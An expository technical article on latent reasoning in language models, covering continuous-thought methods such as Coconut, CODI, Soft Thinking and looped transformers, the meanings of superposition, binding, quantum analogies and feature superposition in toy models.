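# Superposed Concepts in Continuous Hidden States: Whether Neural Networks Represent Them and Reason Over Them

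## How latent reasoning keeps thought in vectors instead of words

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its input and output are tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Everything in between is arithmetic on vectors, which are long lists of numbers. *The Latent Space*, a survey by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), calls the space of tokens the verbal space and the space of vectors the latent space.

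When solving hard problems, models usually first write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps in tokens that they read back as they work towards an answer. In latent reasoning, the intermediate steps stay as vectors, and the model produces words later or less often. Proponents hope that a single vector can hold several concepts or lines of reasoning at once, whereas a token names only one. To judge whether it can, we need to know something about what happens when a model turns a vector into a word.

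### From one token to the next

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes all the tokens of a text through the same stack of layers. For example, a transformer might be given a description of a maze and have to continue the words "so the next turn is". Software first cuts the text into tokens. An embedding table then maps each token to a vector of $d$ numbers, which is the same wherever that token occurs. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each position in the text that passes up through the layers.

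Each layer adds two things to the running vector. Attention brings in information from elsewhere in the text: it compares the vector at one position with the vectors at earlier positions, gives each of them a weight, and adds a weighted sum of what they hold. Through attention, the vector above "is" can pick up where the walls of the maze are. A feed-forward layer, a small network also known as an MLP, then works on each position by itself and adds its own result. Leaving out the rescaling steps that keep the numbers in range, one layer amounts to

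$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{new}} = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(x').$$

The value after any layer is a hidden state. The last one, $h_t$ at position $t$, goes to the unembedding, a table $W$ that yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: it exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, write the step as

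$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t).$$

In the final step, called sampling, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities or takes the most likely one. It then adds the token to the text, looks up the token's vector in the embedding table, and repeats the process.

Suppose a model gives "left" a probability of 48%, "right" 45%, and a handful of other words the rest. If "left" is drawn, the next pass begins with the embedding of "left", the same vector it would begin with if "left" had a probability of 99%. The near-tie is lost from the input but not from the model, because attention at later positions can still read the vectors computed at this one. However, attention in a given layer reads only what other positions held at that same layer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial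 Depth*, observe that the written token is therefore the only way for the results of later layers in a transformer to reach earlier ones. A conclusion that first forms in a later layer must be written as a word before earlier layers can build on it.

### How much a token carries

A choice among $N$ options carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits, so a token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most about 17 bits, the figure that *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) uses. A hidden state of 5,120 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 81,920 bits, as much as nearly 4,800 tokens. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) makes the same calculation for a smaller model, whose 2,048 numbers of 16 bits take up 32,768 bits, enough in theory for about 1,931 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256.

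Seventeen bits is the maximum a draw can convey, reached only when every token is equally likely. The draw between "left" and "right" conveys between one and two bits. The essay *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* divides the loss into two stages, from the vector to a probability distribution and from the distribution to one sampled token. Most of the loss occurs in the second stage. A vocabulary has far more entries than a hidden state has coordinates, so the complete list of probabilities, kept to full precision, would in principle determine the last hidden state almost exactly, whereas a single token drawn from that list conveys far too little to do so.

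The figure of 81,920 bits needs a heavier discount. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tools Need Not Speak in Text*, give general formulas for the capacity of $n$ tokens and of $m$ vectors:

$$C_{\text{text}} = n \log_2 |V|, \qquad C_{\text{latent}} = m\, d_{\text{eff}} \log_2 B.$$

Here $|V|$ is the vocabulary size, $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of coordinates that vary in a useful way, and $B$ is the number of distinguishable values each of those coordinates can take. Setting $d_{\text{eff}} = 5{,}120$ and $B = 2^{16}$ reproduces the 81,920 bits. This calculation assumes that all the coordinates vary independently, that every combination of values can occur, and that changing the last binary digit of one coordinate affects later layers. Trained networks don't fully meet any of these assumptions. Liu and colleagues add that, even with realistic values, the usable amount of information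 depends on how well one network can write into the vector and how well another can read it.

Usable information is the information that a particular reader can extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates it with an opponent's encrypted messages, which in the classical sense contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans but have no usable information for someone who cannot break the code. The theory therefore measures information relative to a specified class of readers. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the idea to neural networks, where a vector can encode a fact in a form so tangled that a simple reader recovers almost nothing.

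Another reason not to treat the bits as a store of extra knowledge is that a hidden state is a fixed function of the tokens before it. Anyone with the text and the model could recompute it, so it holds no fact about the maze that the text and the model's weights did not already supply. A vector can save the next pass work by carrying forward comparisons, rankings of options and partial results that it would otherwise have to recompute, but bits of storage are a poor measure of this advantage.

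### The case for postponing words

One argument for keeping reasoning in vectors is that writing it out in words wastes computation. Hao and colleagues point out that most tokens in a written chain of thought are there for fluency and a few require difficult planning, yet a standard model spends nearly the same computation on each. Another argument is that a fixed vocabulary captures some meanings badly. *Reasoning Beyond Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of nostalgia, a blend of joy, sadness and memory.

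The most relevant argument for latent reasoning is that it avoids early commitment. Once a model samples "left", its later steps build on that choice, and if the choice is wrong, the model must backtrack to avoid a wrong answer. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, argue that a model that keeps the whole distribution can put off the decision until later steps have made it easier. Hao and colleagues compare the result to breadth-first search, which examines every option one step away, then every option two steps away, instead of following one path to its end. However, a model could be good at forming a vector for a concept such as nostalgia without being able to search with a vector that keeps both "left" and "right" open.

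The added freedom may not help. Luke Zettlemoyer, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said in Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* (2025) that text has been an extremely successful source of reasoning patterns, and that a continuous space opens up many possibilities that may be of no use. Human writing gives a model countless examples of how one sentence of an argument leads to the next, but none of how one vector should lead to another. Each method of latent reasoning needs some way to deal with this lack of examples.

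### Feeding the last hidden state back

The most direct method skips the unembedding, the sampling and the embedding, and uses the last hidden state itself as the next input. Hao and colleagues named their version Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought". In ordinary generation the input at position $t+1$ is $e(x_{t+1})$, the embedding of the sampled token. In Coconut's latent mode the rule is

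$$\text{input}_{t+1} = h_t.$$

Such a vector is called a latent thought. A special marker after the question starts the latent stretch and another ends it, after which the model generates tokens as usual. If the stretch begins at position $i$, the model's input at a later position $t$ is the sequence $e(x_1), \dots, e(x_i), h_i, h_{i+1}, \dots, h_{t-1}$, so the model can attend to every earlier thought as well as the question. The final layer has already rescaled each $h_t$, which keeps the values from growing as they are repeatedly fed back in. Hao and colleagues considered training a small classifier to end the latent stretch, but for simplicity they generally fixed the number of thoughts in advance.

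A model has to be trained to use such inputs, but no dataset contains correct latent thoughts to imitate. Coconut therefore uses a staged curriculum that starts with written reasoning and removes it from the front. Suppose a training problem has three written steps, each to be replaced by two latent thoughts. At the initial stage, the model trains on the question, the three steps and the answer. Stage one replaces the first step with two latent thoughts. Stage two also replaces the second step, leaving four latent thoughts followed by step three and the answer. At stage three, only six latent thoughts remain between the question and the answer.

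At every stage the training loss covers only the text after the thoughts. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) writes this compactly, with $S^{(k+1 \dots M)}$ for the remaining steps of a chain of $M$ and a single latent state $h_k$ for the thoughts at stage $k$:

$$\mathcal{L}^{(k)} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p\left(S^{(k+1 \dots M)} \mid h_k, x\right)\right].$$

In this formula, the loss is low when a thought makes the rest of the solution predictable, whatever the thought contains. The deleted steps do not appear in the formula, so $h_k$ need not compress them, although the paper describes the training as learning to do so. Hao and colleagues also stress that the objective does not encourage a thought to summarise the sentence it replaced. A thought may therefore hold several candidate steps, one step, or something that corresponds to no sentence.

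Latent thoughts can be trained because they keep the whole computation differentiable, so the error at the answer can flow backward through each thought and adjust the calculations that produced it. In ordinary generation, sampling blocks that flow, as Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* notes. But latent thoughts make training slower because each one depends on the one before, so training with $n$ thoughts takes $n+1$ sequential passes through the model.

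Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, keep the feedback loop but drop the stages, on the grounds that a model can forget at one stage what it learned at the last. They also put a small trainable network between output and input:

$$\text{input}_{t+1} = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathrm{MLP}(h_t)).$$

CODI learns by self-distillation, a procedure in which one model serves as both teacher and student. As teacher, the model sees the written chain of thought and learns to produce it along with the answer. As student, it sees only the question, generates a fixed number of latent thoughts, and must then produce the same answer. A third loss ties the two runs together at a single place, the colon in "The answer is:". There it penalises the difference between the student's hidden state and the teacher's, averaged over all $M$ layers:

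$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M} \left| h^{l}_{\text{teacher}} - h^{l}_{\text{student}} \right|.$$

Training adjusts only the student's side of this difference. Shen and colleagues chose the colon because attention has by then gathered what the reasoning contributed, and the answer has not yet appeared. They also cut the last written step from the teacher's text because it states the result, which the teacher could copy. CODI thus supervises the state that the thoughts lead to but, like Coconut, does not specify what the thoughts contain.

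A newer design, *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026), feeds the top-layer state into the next step during ordinary text generation.

### Feeding back a weighted average of embeddings

Hidden states and embeddings are not always in the same space. Zhang and colleagues explain that models with fewer than about seven billion parameters typically use one table for both embedding and unembedding, which keeps outputs and inputs roughly aligned. Larger models usually have separate tables, so a hidden state fed into the first layer is unlike any input that layer has received before. Zhang and colleagues doubt that retraining fixes this mismatch well.

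Their method, Soft Thinking, needs no training. The model computes its probabilities as usual, but instead of drawing a token it averages the embeddings of all of them, each weighted by its probability:

$$\text{input}_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{|V|} p[k]\, e(k).$$

The result is a soft token. In the maze, the next input would be 0.48 times the embedding of "left" plus 0.45 times that of "right" plus small amounts of the others. In practice, the method first discards the least likely tokens and rescales the rest. A soft token always lies between the embeddings of existing words, while a Coconut thought does not have this restriction.

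Zhang and colleagues justify the average with an approximation. The exact probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ would require trying every possible next token $t$ and weighting each outcome:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} p(t \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, t) \approx p\Big(y \,\Big|\, x, \sum_{t} p(t \mid x)\, t\Big).$$

The left side averages over many separate runs, while the right side is a single run on the average input. Over $m$ steps the exact sum has $|V|^m$ terms, so using a single run would avoid an enormous amount of computation. But the two sides are sure to agree only if the probability of the answer changes linearly as the input moves from one token towards another. Attention and feed-forward layers are not linear, and nothing in the method makes them behave linearly. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model treats an equal mix of two tokens as two possibilities or as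 a distorted version of one token.

Ordinary training never gives a model mixtures of embeddings as input, and a long run of them can end in repetition. Zhang and colleagues therefore monitor the entropy of the distribution, $H(p) = -\sum_k p[k] \log p[k]$, which is low when one token dominates. When the entropy stays below a threshold for a set number of consecutive steps, the software inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model writes its answer in normally sampled tokens.

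### Repeating layers before any output

In a looped, or recurrent-depth, transformer the vector goes round inside a single position before any token comes out. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, divide the stack into an opening block $P$, a core block $R$ that can repeat, and a closing block $C$ that includes the unembedding:

$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, r, \qquad p = C(s_r).$$

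The starting state $s_0$ is random noise. The core receives the processed input $e$ again on every round, so that the state continues to depend on the question and settles towards a result independent of $s_0$. Geiping and colleagues' large model has two opening layers, four core layers and two closing layers; with 32 rounds, these eight layers give an effective depth of $2 + 4 \times 32 + 2 = 132$ layers. The number of rounds varies at random during training, which prepares the model for different amounts of computation later. They hope that repeated passes in a high-dimensional space will let a model explore many directions at once and capture kinds of thinking that are hard to put into words, such as spatial intuition.

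Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, repeat the entire stack $\mathcal{M}$ between embedding and unembedding:

$$F^{(t)} = \text{unembed} \circ \underbrace{\mathcal{M} \circ \cdots \circ \mathcal{M}}_{t \text{ times}} \circ \text{embed}.$$

With $t = 1$, this is an ordinary transformer. After each round, an exit gate estimates the probability that the model should stop there. The loop ends once the accumulated probability passes a chosen threshold, so easy tokens can take fewer rounds than hard ones.

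Chen and colleagues class such loops as vertical because they add depth at one position, and methods like Coconut and Soft Thinking as horizontal because they add a series of thoughts along the text. The difference affects how long a model can reason without producing a word. A looped model still emits a token at every position, and *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* notes that no hidden state builds up across the whole text, so the model can do only a bounded amount of hidden work per token. Raschka points out that looping does not by itself remove the written chain of thought; it adds computation before the next token, as extra layers would. The design may already be in commercial use. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI built its Astra model with recurrent depth. The report set off a debate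 over whether models are moving towards "neuralese", reasoning in a form that people cannot read.

### Ways of looking inside a vector

The logit lens is one of three main tools researchers use to find out what a hidden state or latent thought contains. It applies the model's unembedding to a vector that would not normally be decoded into a word, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. *Lapras* (2026) does this with latent thoughts, computing $\mathrm{softmax}(W h / \tau)$, where the temperature $\tau$ sharpens or flattens the distribution. The entropy is low when most of the probability is on one token and high when it is spread over several.

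A probe is a simple model trained to predict a property from hidden states, such as whether the exit of a maze is to the left. If it succeeds, the hidden states contain information about that property in a form that this kind of probe can extract, but the language model itself may not use that information.

A causal intervention tests whether the model uses what a hidden state represents. The experimenter changes or removes part of the state, or swaps in the corresponding state from a run on a different maze, and checks whether the model's answer changes accordingly.

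## Three meanings of superposition, and what reasoning over one requires

Papers on latent reasoning use the word "superposition" for several things, often without specifying which. Yu and colleagues, for example, write that latent thoughts can encode superpositions of several reasoning paths, and also that latent space lets a model blend its thoughts. A vector that keeps two paths separate would support a different kind of reasoning from one that merges them into something new. Interpretability researchers also use the word in an older sense, which is about how networks store information and doesn't involve reasoning paths.

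### Three definitions

Feature superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as being written in French or mentioning a dog. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe a hidden state as a sum of feature directions $w_i$, each multiplied by the value $f_i$ of its feature:

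$$h = \sum_i f_i\, w_i.$$

A space of $m$ dimensions can hold at most $m$ directions at right angles to one another, so when features outnumber dimensions, some of their directions must overlap. Under the definition Shi and colleagues adopt, each feature's direction overlaps with at least one other, but a single decoder can still recover every feature's value to a stated accuracy. The features need not be mutually exclusive. For example, a sentence can be in French and also mention a dog.

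In a superposition of alternatives, one vector holds several competing candidates, not all of which are right. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, define it as a hidden state that encodes a distribution over several candidate continuations. They call it forced if the experimenter builds the mixture into the input, as Soft Thinking does by averaging embeddings, and learned if it emerges from training on a task that rewards exploring several paths. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, add that the vector must hold incorrect candidates alongside the correct one, since there is little or no competition if nearly all the weight is on steps that lead to the right answer.

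A blended concept is a vector with one definite meaning that lies between or outside the meanings of existing words, as in the earlier example of nostalgia. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that the real advantage of latent reasoning may be a related flexibility, the ability to express intermediate computations that match no token.

Evidence for one kind of superposition is not evidence for another. A network could pack thousands of features into a few hundred dimensions and never hold two rival answers at once. The reverse is also possible, as *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) shows. It proves that a transformer can search a graph with thoughts that each hold many nodes at once. The token embeddings in the proof are all orthogonal, so the construction has a superposition of alternatives but no feature superposition among its tokens.

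### Red, blue or purple

Suppose a hidden state has three coordinates, with red = (1, 0, 0), blue = (0, 1, 0) and cube = (0, 0, 1). The vector (1, 0, 1) is the sum of red and cube. It represents an object with both properties, so there is no need to choose between them.

This sum is not feature superposition either, because three features fit at right angles in three dimensions. A fourth feature would have to overlap with the others. Suppose the fourth feature is metal, with direction $(1,1,1)/\sqrt{3}$, and each feature is measured by its inner product with the hidden state, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. A red cube then gives a metal reading of $2/\sqrt{3}$, about 1.15, even if the cube is wooden. That is higher than the 1 that metal alone would give. This false reading is called interference, and it is severe here because there are only three dimensions. In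 thousands of dimensions, the overlaps can be much smaller.

The vector (½, ½, 0) is ambiguous in another way. It could represent an object that is partly red and partly blue, an even guess between red and blue, or the colour purple. Existing theory gives no fixed meaning to the ½. Shi and colleagues describe a feature's coefficient as its intensity. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) note that in some approaches the coefficient might correspond to the model's confidence that a concept is present.

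Only what later layers do with the vector settles which meaning it has. The three meanings call for different answers to the same questions:

| Question | Red and blue | Red or blue | Purple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is any part of the object red? | Yes | Yes, with probability ½ | No |
| Is it one colour all over? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What follows if it turns out not to be red? | A contradiction | It is blue | Nothing new |

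Separating these cases requires a nonlinear step, because any linear map $A$ turns the mixture into $\tfrac12 A(\text{red}) + \tfrac12 A(\text{blue})$, whatever the mixture means. One network might compute the smaller of the red and blue coordinates, which is 0 for pure red, 0 for pure blue and ½ for the mixture, and use that number to favour the word "purple". Another might instead treat red and blue as alternatives, using later evidence that the object is not red to turn the mixture into (0, 1, 0). A logit lens applied to the vector (½, ½, 0) could still show "red" and "blue" with equal scores in both networks.

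Even two clearly visible tokens may not be meaningful alternatives. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that many soft tokens mix items such as "(" and "{". Such a mixture reflects uncertainty about punctuation rather than exploration of two lines of reasoning.

### Keeping track of what belongs to what

Adding vectors together causes a further problem when the parts belong to different objects. Suppose that a model represents "Anna in Paris" as Anna + Paris, and "Ben in Rome" as Ben + Rome. The order of addition makes no difference, so

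$$(\text{Anna} + \text{Paris}) + (\text{Ben} + \text{Rome}) = (\text{Anna} + \text{Rome}) + (\text{Ben} + \text{Paris}).$$

The sum records two people and two cities but not who is where, which is an example of the binding problem. McCoy and colleagues illustrate it with "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", which would have the same sum. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) gives the example of a red apple and a green pear, which a network could confuse with a green apple and a red pear. It traces a simple form of the problem to a 1961 work by Frank Rosenblatt. The problem was later called the "superposition catastrophe", which uses "superposition" in yet another sense.

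One solution is to give each role its own subspace, a set of coordinates reserved for it. For example, the first two coordinates could hold Anna's city and the last two Ben's. If Paris is (1, 0) and Rome is (0, 1), then Anna in Paris and Ben in Rome is (1, 0, 0, 1), and the swapped arrangement is (0, 1, 1, 0).

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a more general solution in 1990, the tensor product representation. It divides a structure into fillers, here the cities, and roles, here the people whose cities they are. The tensor product $f \otimes r$ of a filler and a role is a table of every coordinate of one multiplied by every coordinate of the other. The whole structure is the sum

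$$T = \sum_k f_k \otimes r_k.$$

Multiplying $T$ by an unbinding vector $u_k$ recovers $f_k$, the filler of role $k$. The inner product of $u_k$ is 1 with role $k$ and 0 with every other role, so all the other terms vanish. McCoy and colleagues note that this procedure is exact if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that no role is a weighted sum of the others, and can still be accurate if they are not. If Anna is (1, 0) and Ben is (0, 1), the method reduces to the reserved coordinates above.

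*Learning and analyzing vector encoding of symbolic representations* (2018) explains that a tensor product's size is the filler's dimension times the role's, so binding a filler and a role of 1,000 numbers each takes a table of a million. Holographic reduced representations save space by compressing this table with circular convolution. But *Vector symbolic architectures for context-free grammars* (2020) classes them as lossy. The recovered filler is noisy, so a clean-up step has to match it to a known symbol.

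Greff and colleagues argued in 2020 that existing neural networks could not bind information flexibly, but more recent evidence on language models is much more favourable. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues fitted tensor product formulas to the hidden representations of seven large language models. When they replaced a model's own representations with the fitted ones, its behaviour stayed largely the same. They could also edit a word's role. After they moved "clever" from the subject's adjective to the object's in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

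McCoy and colleagues doubt that the models learned a separate feature for every pairing, such as cats-as-subject and cats-as-object, because this would take an enormous number of features and because their formulas also worked for pairings missing from the data used to fit them, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, studied a lighter form of binding in small networks trained from scratch. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", a network has to answer "tall". The networks learned to add a shared identifier to the vectors of each matching pair, and swapping the identifiers switched the answer to the other attribute in 100% of trials. The mechanism depended on varied training data. When every token could serve only as an entity or only as an attribute during training, swapping switched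 the answer in 44% of trials. Binding appears to be less tidy in large models. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which covers nine models, reports that retrieval by position becomes unreliable for entities in the middle of a context, and that models combine it with two other mechanisms.

A transformer can link a person to a city by adding the same identifier vector to both, because the vectors for Alice and Bob sit at different positions. This would fail inside a single latent thought, where all the vectors are summed. If Alice and Paris share identifier $i$, and Bob and Rome share $j$, the sum is Alice + Paris + Bob + Rome + $2i + 2j$, which stays the same if the cities are swapped. A latent thought that holds several facts in one vector needs a stronger way to link each person to a city, such as reserved coordinates or tensor products.

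Alternatives make the problem harder still. Suppose that a model knows that Anna and Ben are in different cities, but not which is where. Using tensor products, it could average "Anna in Paris, Ben in Rome" and "Anna in Rome, Ben in Paris":

$$\tfrac12(\text{Paris} \otimes \text{Anna} + \text{Rome} \otimes \text{Ben}) + \tfrac12(\text{Rome} \otimes \text{Anna} + \text{Paris} \otimes \text{Ben}).$$

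If they had to be in the same city instead, the model would average "both in Paris" and "both in Rome". That average contains the same four terms with the same weights, so the two cases have the same vector. Binding cities to people preserves each possibility on its own, but averaging the possibilities loses which facts go together. The model could label each possibility with a further factor, since tensor products can be nested. *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (2016) nests them by building roles out of other fillers and roles. However, each extra factor multiplies the size of the vector again.

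Whether this loss of information matters depends on the task. An unstructured sum of places is enough for a search that only has to establish which places are reachable, and the construction by Zhu, Hao and colleagues keeps only this sum. A model that has to report the route or compare two multi-step plans must also represent which steps belong together.

### How far the quantum comparison goes

Zhu, Hao and colleagues compare latent thoughts to superposition states in quantum mechanics and written tokens to collapsed states, and they say that the final answer step "measures" the thought. The comparison is partly right. A quantum state is a weighted sum of basic states, such as $\alpha\,|\text{red}\rangle + \beta\,|\text{blue}\rangle$, and measuring it yields one outcome. In their construction, a latent thought is a weighted sum of embeddings, and the final step outputs one of two possible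 answers.

The weights differ, however. In quantum mechanics, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are complex numbers called amplitudes, and the probability of each outcome is the squared size of its amplitude. Two routes to the same outcome with amplitudes of ½ and −½ cancel, so the outcome never occurs, even though either route alone would give it a probability of ¼. The coefficients in a hidden state are real numbers. They can also cancel, but no general rule turns their squares into probabilities. In the graph-search construction, the answer is always whichever of the two candidates has the larger weight.

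Measuring a quantum state also generally changes it. After a measurement gives "red", the state is red, and measuring it again cannot recover $\alpha$ and $\beta$. But a hidden state is a list of numbers in a computer's memory, so researchers can copy it, apply a logit lens and many probes to the copy, and let the model continue from the unchanged original. When a network loses a mixture, the cause is its weights or the sampling of a token, and a different design or different training might prevent the loss.

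Two other differences between quantum states and latent thoughts affect what a latent thought could compute. Quantum states evolve linearly between measurements, so each component develops as if the others were absent. Nonlinear layers don't guarantee this, so a network has to learn to keep its components from disturbing one another. Describing $n$ quantum bits can also take $2^n$ amplitudes, whereas describing a hidden state with 5,120 dimensions takes only 5,120 numbers. A latent thought therefore doesn't have the exponentially large state space of a quantum computer.

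Even the plus sign can mean something else. Aerts and Czachor, in *Quantum Aspects of Semantic Analysis and Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, observe that someone trained in quantum information would read the sum in Smolensky's representation as "or", whereas Smolensky meant "and". Physicists combine facts that hold together with a product, and use the sum for alternatives. If the first factor is Anna's city and the second is Ben's, the two states of knowledge that tensor product binding confused become

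$$\tfrac12(\text{Paris} \otimes \text{Rome} + \text{Rome} \otimes \text{Paris}) \quad \text{and} \quad \tfrac12(\text{Paris} \otimes \text{Paris} + \text{Rome} \otimes \text{Rome}),$$

which are different vectors. But the convention is expensive. For ten people and ten cities, Smolensky's sum needs 100 coordinates and the physicists' product needs ten billion.

### Four conditions for reasoning over alternatives

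To reason over a superposition of alternatives, a model must represent several candidates at once and transform each appropriately, and the result must affect its answer. An explanation that assumes only one candidate must also fit the behaviour less well. Forming a mixed vector is therefore not enough. Suppose that in a maze, left leads to a bridge and right to a tunnel, and only the tunnel leads out.

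Logit lenses and probes can show whether left and right are both present in a latent thought. Both must appear in the same thought about the same maze, because an average over many mazes can look mixed even if each thought holds only left or only right. A probe may also pick up something that training never put there. Shi and colleagues describe a result that a decoder can read the logical AND of any two inputs from suitable random one-layer networks. A linear probe can also miss a feature that a nonlinear decoder may recover, so its failure doesn't prove the feature is absent.

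Appropriate transformation means that the next thought holds the bridge and the tunnel, the places to which left and right lead. If $F$ is the model's next step, the requirement is roughly

$$F(\tfrac12\,\text{left} + \tfrac12\,\text{right}) \approx \tfrac12 F(\text{left}) + \tfrac12 F(\text{right}).$$

An experimenter can run the model on "left", on "right" and on the mixture, and compare the results. In a related test, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues replaced a soft token with its most probable token and measured how much the later hidden states changed. If those states barely change, the other candidates in the mixture have little effect. A more selective test is to remove only "right" from the first thought. The tunnel should then disappear from the second thought while the bridge remains.

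Testing whether the result affects the answer requires causal interventions. The simplest is to remove all the latent thoughts, but the outcome is hard to interpret. If accuracy falls, the thoughts mattered, but perhaps for a reason unrelated to alternatives. If accuracy holds steady, other circuits in the model may have compensated, as Aswal and colleagues point out. They therefore also used causal tracing, which runs the model on an altered prompt, restores selected hidden states from the original run and measures how much of the original output returns. To test the alternatives themselves, the experimenter would alter only the tunnel component and check whether the model still finds the way out. The change should be small, because a large one can push the hidden state outside its normal range.

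Even a model that passes these tests may be following a single candidate. It might find the exit during its first pass over the question and carry the answer through the latent thoughts, with "left" present only as residual uncertainty. Matched controls help rule this out. Aswal and colleagues trained a model with the same curriculum as Coconut, but with fixed learned tokens in place of the vectors that Coconut feeds back. If such a control shows the same apparent search, the feedback loop cannot be producing it.

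The choice of task can also help show whether a model follows several paths or guesses one. In a maze with three two-way junctions and one way out, a model that guesses at each junction and has no time to backtrack escapes one time in eight, while a model that follows every branch always escapes. Accuracy well above one in eight is therefore evidence against guessing a single path, unless the model can avoid guessing by working backward from the exit. To prevent this, the maze has to branch just as much in that direction.

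## Evidence that features share dimensions inside models

Feature superposition matters for latent reasoning because it limits how much one vector can hold and how accurately later layers can read it. It can occur without the model comparing rival answers.

### Why a vector has room for extra features

Only $d$ directions fit at right angles in $d$ dimensions, but far more fit if small overlaps are acceptable. Suppose someone picks directions at random, each as a vector of length 1. The overlap between two of them, measured by their inner product, is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.014 in 5,120 dimensions. The chance that it exceeds some tolerance $\varepsilon$, positive or negative, is at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. Since $N$ directions form about $N^2/2$ pairs, the expected number of pairs that exceed the tolerance stays below one as long as

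$$N < e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}.$$

For 5,120 dimensions and a tolerance of 0.1, this allows about 360,000 directions, or 70 per dimension. A tolerance of 0.2 allows more than $10^{22}$. Conversely, a network can represent $m'$ features with as few as $O(\log m')$ neurons, according to *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024).

The extra features are of use only if later layers can read them. Taking the inner product of a hidden state $h$ with the direction $w_i$ of one feature gives

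$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j\,(w_i \cdot w_j),$$

where the sum is the interference from all the other features. If $k$ features are present at strength 1 and their overlaps have random signs, the interference is typically about $\sqrt{k/d}$. With 50 features present it is about 0.1, so a cut-off of 0.5 almost always separates the features that are present from those that are absent. With 5,000 present it is about 1, as large as the signal itself, and no cut-off works. Dense packing therefore depends on sparsity, which means that each feature is absent most of the time. Language probably meets this condition, since most sentences have nothing to do with dogs or tax law.

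### Five features in two dimensions

The idea that networks exploit this room is older than 2022, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, knew of no earlier unambiguous demonstration in a neural network. They built small networks for which they had chosen the features themselves. The input $x$ is a list of $n$ feature values. Each is 0 with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into $m$ numbers and then tries to restore it:

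$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that the network gives to feature $i$, and ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by an importance $I_i$:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

One experiment used 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. A version of the model without the ReLU stored only the five most important features at every level of sparsity. The full version did the same when every feature was always present, but it stored more as sparsity rose. The less important features began sharing dimensions first, followed by the most important ones. Results were similar for 80 features in 20 dimensions.

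The first arrangement to appear was a pair of features in exactly opposite directions. Suppose they share one dimension with value $h$, where one feature is stored as +1 and the other as −1. The network computes the first as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$, which recovers either feature exactly if the other is absent. Without the ReLU, the absent feature would be read as −1 instead of 0. If both are present at equal strength, they cancel and both outputs are 0.

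With more features, the directions can spread out into regular polygons, as *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) notes. Five features in two dimensions can form a pentagon, with directions 72° apart. Each direction has an overlap of $\cos 72° = 0.309$ with its two neighbours and $\cos 144° = -0.809$ with the other two. A bias of −0.309 is just enough to remove the false reading that one feature causes in its neighbours. The outputs for features of strength 1 are then as follows:

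| Features present | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

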